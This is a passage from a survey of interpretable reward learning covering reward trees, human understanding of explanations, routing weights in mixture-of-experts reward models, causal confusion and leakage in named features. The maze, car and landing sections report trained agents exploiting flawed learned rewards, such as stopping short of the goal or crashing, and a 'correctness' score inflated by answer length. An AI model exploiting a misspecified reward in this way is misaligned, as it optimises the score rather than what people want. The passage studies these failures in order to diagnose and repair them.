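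Suppose routes A and B each last ten steps and score −10 and +10. Each step's share of the score is then −1 on A and +1 on B. Six of A's steps are within 30 centimetres of the laptop, and none of B's are. With a single region, the reward is zero everywhere and the squared error is 20. If the learner splits that region at 30 centimetres, the near region gets −1 and the rest gets (4 × −1 + 10 × 1) / 14 = 0.43, which cuts the error to 11.4.

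At each stage the learner tries every region, measurement and threshold, and makes the split that lowers the error most. When the tree reaches its maximum size, the learner undoes the splits one at a time and keeps the size that minimises

error in fitting the comparisons + α × number of regions

A larger α gives a smaller tree, which is easier to read but may fit people's answers less well.

A developer can view the finished tree as a diagram, a list of rules or a coloured map. They can also list the regions that any attempt at the task passed through and add up its score by hand. If a region looks suspicious, they can use the history of splits and merges to trace when it first appeared.

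Bewley and Lecue tested the method on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft, crossing a maze to reach food, and driving a car to a goal. Each used about 600 comparisons, or roughly an hour of human time. When a program answered the comparisons according to the true reward, agents trained on the learned trees matched an agent trained on the true reward in the pendulum and car tasks, and did slightly worse in the other two. The maze tree needed only nine regions. When 62 people answered, agents did nearly as well as before in the pendulum and landing tasks but failed in the maze and car tasks.

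These experiments didn't include a neural-network reward trained on the same comparisons, so they don't show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable tree. The 62 people only compared behaviours and weren't asked to read a tree. Each test in the tree uses one measurement, so the tree would need many small regions to approximate a smooth trade-off between closeness and height.

### What people learn from an explanation

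*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared many ways of explaining a reward to people. Participants had to work harder on rewards with more features and understood them less well, which is discouraging for a reward with as many features as SARM's. Showing participants the reward directly was effective however complex it was, but showing them all or nearly all of the information also increased their workload. For complex rewards, grouping features into broader ones was a good compromise.

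Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, looked at this trade-off more closely, using two measures of understanding. For the first, a person ranks features by importance, and the researchers break the ranking into pairs:

feature ranking score = pairs that appear in both rankings / pairs that appear in either ranking

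If the true order is laptop, tilt, height and someone answers laptop, height, tilt, the two rankings share two pairs and contain four different ones, so the score is 0.5. For the second measure, the person shows what they think the best behaviour would be:

best demonstration score = 1 − (best reward − reward of the person's answer) / (best reward − worst reward)

With the cup owner's weights of (2, 1) and only routes A, B and C available, someone who picks C scores 0.67.

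In one experiment, 51 people saw a five-by-five grid in which every square had a reward between −1 and +1. A coloured map grouped the squares into at most eight regions. Some maps grouped squares with similar rewards, while others grouped them by something irrelevant, such as their column. Participants then ranked features, drew a path to a goal and rated their workload. Sanneman and colleagues correlated the results with each map's distortion, which is the error in predicting the true rewards from the map, and its complexity, which is how much detail it keeps:

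| Correlation between | Rewards that change gradually | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion and feature ranking | −0.97 | −0.83 |
| Distortion and best demonstration | −0.63 | −0.68 |
| Complexity and workload | 0.23 (not significant) | 0.53 |

The correlation of −0.97 mainly shows that people could read the maps, since anyone who correctly reads a map with the wrong values will rank the features wrongly. Using that knowledge to plan a path was harder. In a second experiment, 47 people worked with rewards that depended on colour. More accurate maps again went with better rankings, but not with significantly better paths. Sanneman and colleagues point to the more complicated pictures in that experiment as a possible explanation.

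*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) found a similar separation. In a statistical analysis, four measures of how well a person's reward matches a robot's fell into two groups, one about features and weights and the other about the resulting behaviour. A quiz about the weights is therefore a poor substitute for asking people what the robot will do.

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people can understand a structured reward. The participants were 124 students who had not studied computer science or taken an AI course. They watched a program play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose what a tank should attack. Some students saw bars that split the program's expected future score into six named parts, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. Some saw maps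 of the objects that most affected the program's calculations, some saw both explanations, and some saw neither. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the target before seeing the program's choice and any explanation for it. At the end, they described how the program worked.

Only the group with both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. Seeing the named reward parts alone did not significantly improve descriptions, although with about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The group with both explanations also reported a disproportionately high mental load, and for some decisions they predicted the next move worse than every other group. An explanation can evidently help people describe a system well in general without helping them predict its next move.

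### Do routing weights explain a score?

It's tempting to read the router's weights as the explanation for a mixture-of-experts score, and in their first paper on these models Wang and colleagues used those weights to name the experts. Because the weights depend only on the prompt, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, propose looking at each expert's contribution instead:

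contribution = router weight × (expert's score for answer 1 − expert's score for answer 2)

Suppose one expert has a weight of 0.8 and scores the first answer 0.1 higher than the second, while another has a weight of 0.2 and scores the first answer 1.0 lower. Their contributions are +0.08 and −0.20, so the model gives the second answer the higher overall score. Anyone who looked only at the routing weights would attribute this result to the first expert, even though that expert scored the first answer higher.

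To test the idea, Wang and colleagues took one model with 20 experts, trained on Reddit data, and picked out each expert's top examples in three ways:

| Top examples chosen by | Expert agrees with the full model | Removing the expert changes the model's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% |
| Size of the expert's score gap | 85.6% | 7.5% |
| Size of the contribution | 93.4% | 7.9% |

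Contributions look best in the middle column, but this is partly built into the measure, because an expert that contributes a lot to a total will usually be on the winning side. Agreement can also be high because the experts are too similar. When Wang and colleagues left out the training terms that keep experts distinct, all the experts became nearly identical and agreement rose to 99.8%. Removing an expert tests its influence more directly, and the three methods barely differ on that test.

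The training loss also mattered. This model was trained with a loss that encourages sparse and varied contributions. In a model whose loss applied the same terms to routing weights instead, choosing examples by contribution gave only 64.5% agreement.

The new names are more informative. One expert is named "Legal advice questions answered with statute citations and actionable steps", which covers both the subject and the kind of answer the expert favours. On the Reddit data, the correlation between names and experts' behaviour on new examples was 0.42, compared with 0.34 for the earlier models and names. Five annotators also rated the new names highest. But the reward model was slightly less accurate, at 68.6% against 70.4%, and on a larger dataset three of the 20 experts got identical names.

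Routing weights do carry some meaning, though. In the earlier paper, Wang and colleagues trained ten experts on prompts that stated a desired quality, such as clarity or creativity. They then removed the statement and gave more weight to the expert most associated with that quality. With all the weight on that expert, more than 60% of the choices that had been wrong without it became right. Experts picked at random also changed many choices, so some of the effect comes from giving all the weight to any single expert. The matching expert did better than a random one, which is reasonable evidence that its label reflects something about what it computes.

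### Right name, wrong reason

A part can have an accurate name and still be in the reward by mistake. This can happen through causal confusion, where a learner rewards something that merely tends to accompany what people want. A feature network has the same kind of problem when it relies on the wrong one of several correlated coordinates, but here the problem affects the weights.

In the failed car task, for example, the car always started facing right, so it reached goals on the right more easily, and most successful attempts in the data drove straight ahead. People preferred those attempts because the car reached the goal. The learner spreads a trajectory's score evenly over its steps, so it also rewarded staying in a narrow corridor and even some positions in which the car faced away from the goal.

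Bewley and Lecue found this by reading the tree. Reaching the goal earned 0.613 per step, while driving along the corridor with the goal behind the car earned 0.254. Near the end of training, one attempt spent 104 of its 200 steps at the goal and earned about 63 in total. Another spent all 200 steps driving away from the goal and still earned about 51. Both were among the top 10% of attempts by learned reward, so a chart of total reward would not have shown the difference.

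The rule about the corridor fits the comparisons, and it would pass any test of whether names match computations because it measures what it appears to measure. To find the error, someone has to ask whether people would still care about the corridor if the goal were somewhere else.

One remedy is to collect comparisons while the agent is training, so that people see it exploit the mistake and can respond. In the maze, the reward learned from the original data covered the whole upper third, because most routes that got that far went on to the food. The trained agent stopped short of the food. Bewley and Lecue then had one person compare the agent's own attempts during training. When they fixed the reward after 100 attempts, the best-rewarded region still extended beyond the food area, and the agent sometimes stopped outside that area. When they spread the same number of comparisons over 300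 attempts, the region shrank to fit inside the food area, and the agent did almost as well as one trained on the true reward.

The landing task improved in the same way. The first tree rewarded being close to the ground at any speed, so the spacecraft crashed. The second penalised falling too fast, and the landings became softer. These fixes depended on a single participant, and Bewley and Lecue didn't repeat the car task with a person giving feedback during training. They also suggest balancing the data, for example with more goals behind the car, but didn't measure the effect.

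Another remedy is to ask for reasons. This reduced the confusion between colour and size in Hwang and colleagues' experiment with cubes, but a program wrote the reasons, and they were always correct.

### What a name leaves out

A named score can also carry information that its name doesn't mention. This is called leakage in models that make decisions through named concepts. Suppose raters are impressed by long answers, so that a model trained on their ratings computes

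"correctness" = actual correctness + 0.5 × length

An answer with a correctness of 3 and a length of 0 would score 3. A longer answer with a correctness of 2 and a length of 4 would score 4, and a developer would conclude that the second answer was more correct. Raising the weight on "correctness" would then make the language model wordier.

Leakage can enter through the ratings, as in this example, or through later training. If a developer trains the named scores and their weights together to predict people's choices, the scores can drift towards whatever improves the prediction. ArmoRM avoids this drift by keeping its rating predictors fixed, and its verbosity correction addresses leakage through the ratings. In the example, subtracting half the length would restore the right scores of 3 and 2. But if long answers really are more correct on average, a correction that removes all correlation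 with length will also remove some of the credit they deserve.

A direct test for leakage is to change something a feature's name doesn't cover and see whether the feature's score changes. To test a correctness feature, for example, a developer could add harmless repetition to an answer. The same test would help with hand-coded features whose weights are misleading, like heading in Katz and colleagues' driving study.

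Another approach is to give the suspected bias its own named feature. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added four features to reward models for the HH-RLHF dataset: length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt. Their reward has three parts:

reward = score from the text + weighted sum of the four features + interactions between text and features

For the best of ten models, this increased the share of pairs ranked correctly:

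| Input | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Text only | 72% |
| Text and refusal | 74% |
| Text and length | 75% |
| Text and similarity | 77% |
| Text and toxicity | 78% |
| Text and all four features | 83% |

A model can become more accurate without becoming less biased. If people favour long answers, using length more effectively will help the model predict their choices but may also make it more biased. Oprea and Bâra examined the data for bias and found little in any single feature. Preferred responses were only 16 characters longer on average, out of roughly 950, and refusal rates were almost the same for preferred and rejected responses. They suggest that the features matter in combination. But they didn't report whether the model's scores depended less on length once length had its own feature.

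There is good reason to doubt that they would. The text score and the interactions can also respond to length, so setting the length feature's weight to zero would remove only part of length's effect. The refusal feature may also be misnamed. It marked about 72% of all responses as refusals, which seems too high for a dataset that includes many ordinary requests.

Single-word explanations can mislead in a similar way. Oprea and Bâra found that "alcohol" was the word that most raised the score of an answer suggesting breathing exercises instead of drinking. They attribute this to the supportive context. Someone who saw only the word and its contribution might think the model gives higher scores to answers that encourage drinking.

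### Who can repair a reward?

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that explaining a robot's reward function should help people teach it more efficiently, because they can see what it has learned incorrectly. So far, the successful repairs have come from researchers using their own methods. The best example is probably Movva and colleagues' correction of the refusal labels, because a named feature led them to the faulty data.

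An ordinary owner would have to do this without knowing the method or the right answer. A fair test would give people a reward with a planted error, such as the corridor rule, and compare their repairs with those of people who had seen only the robot's behaviour. Developers of language-model rewards could run a similar test now. One of the experts in *Beyond Routing Weights* favours "Broad, tangential exposition rather than direct answers or instruction following", which sounds like a fault. Wang and colleagues don't report whether reducing that expert's influence would improve the reward.
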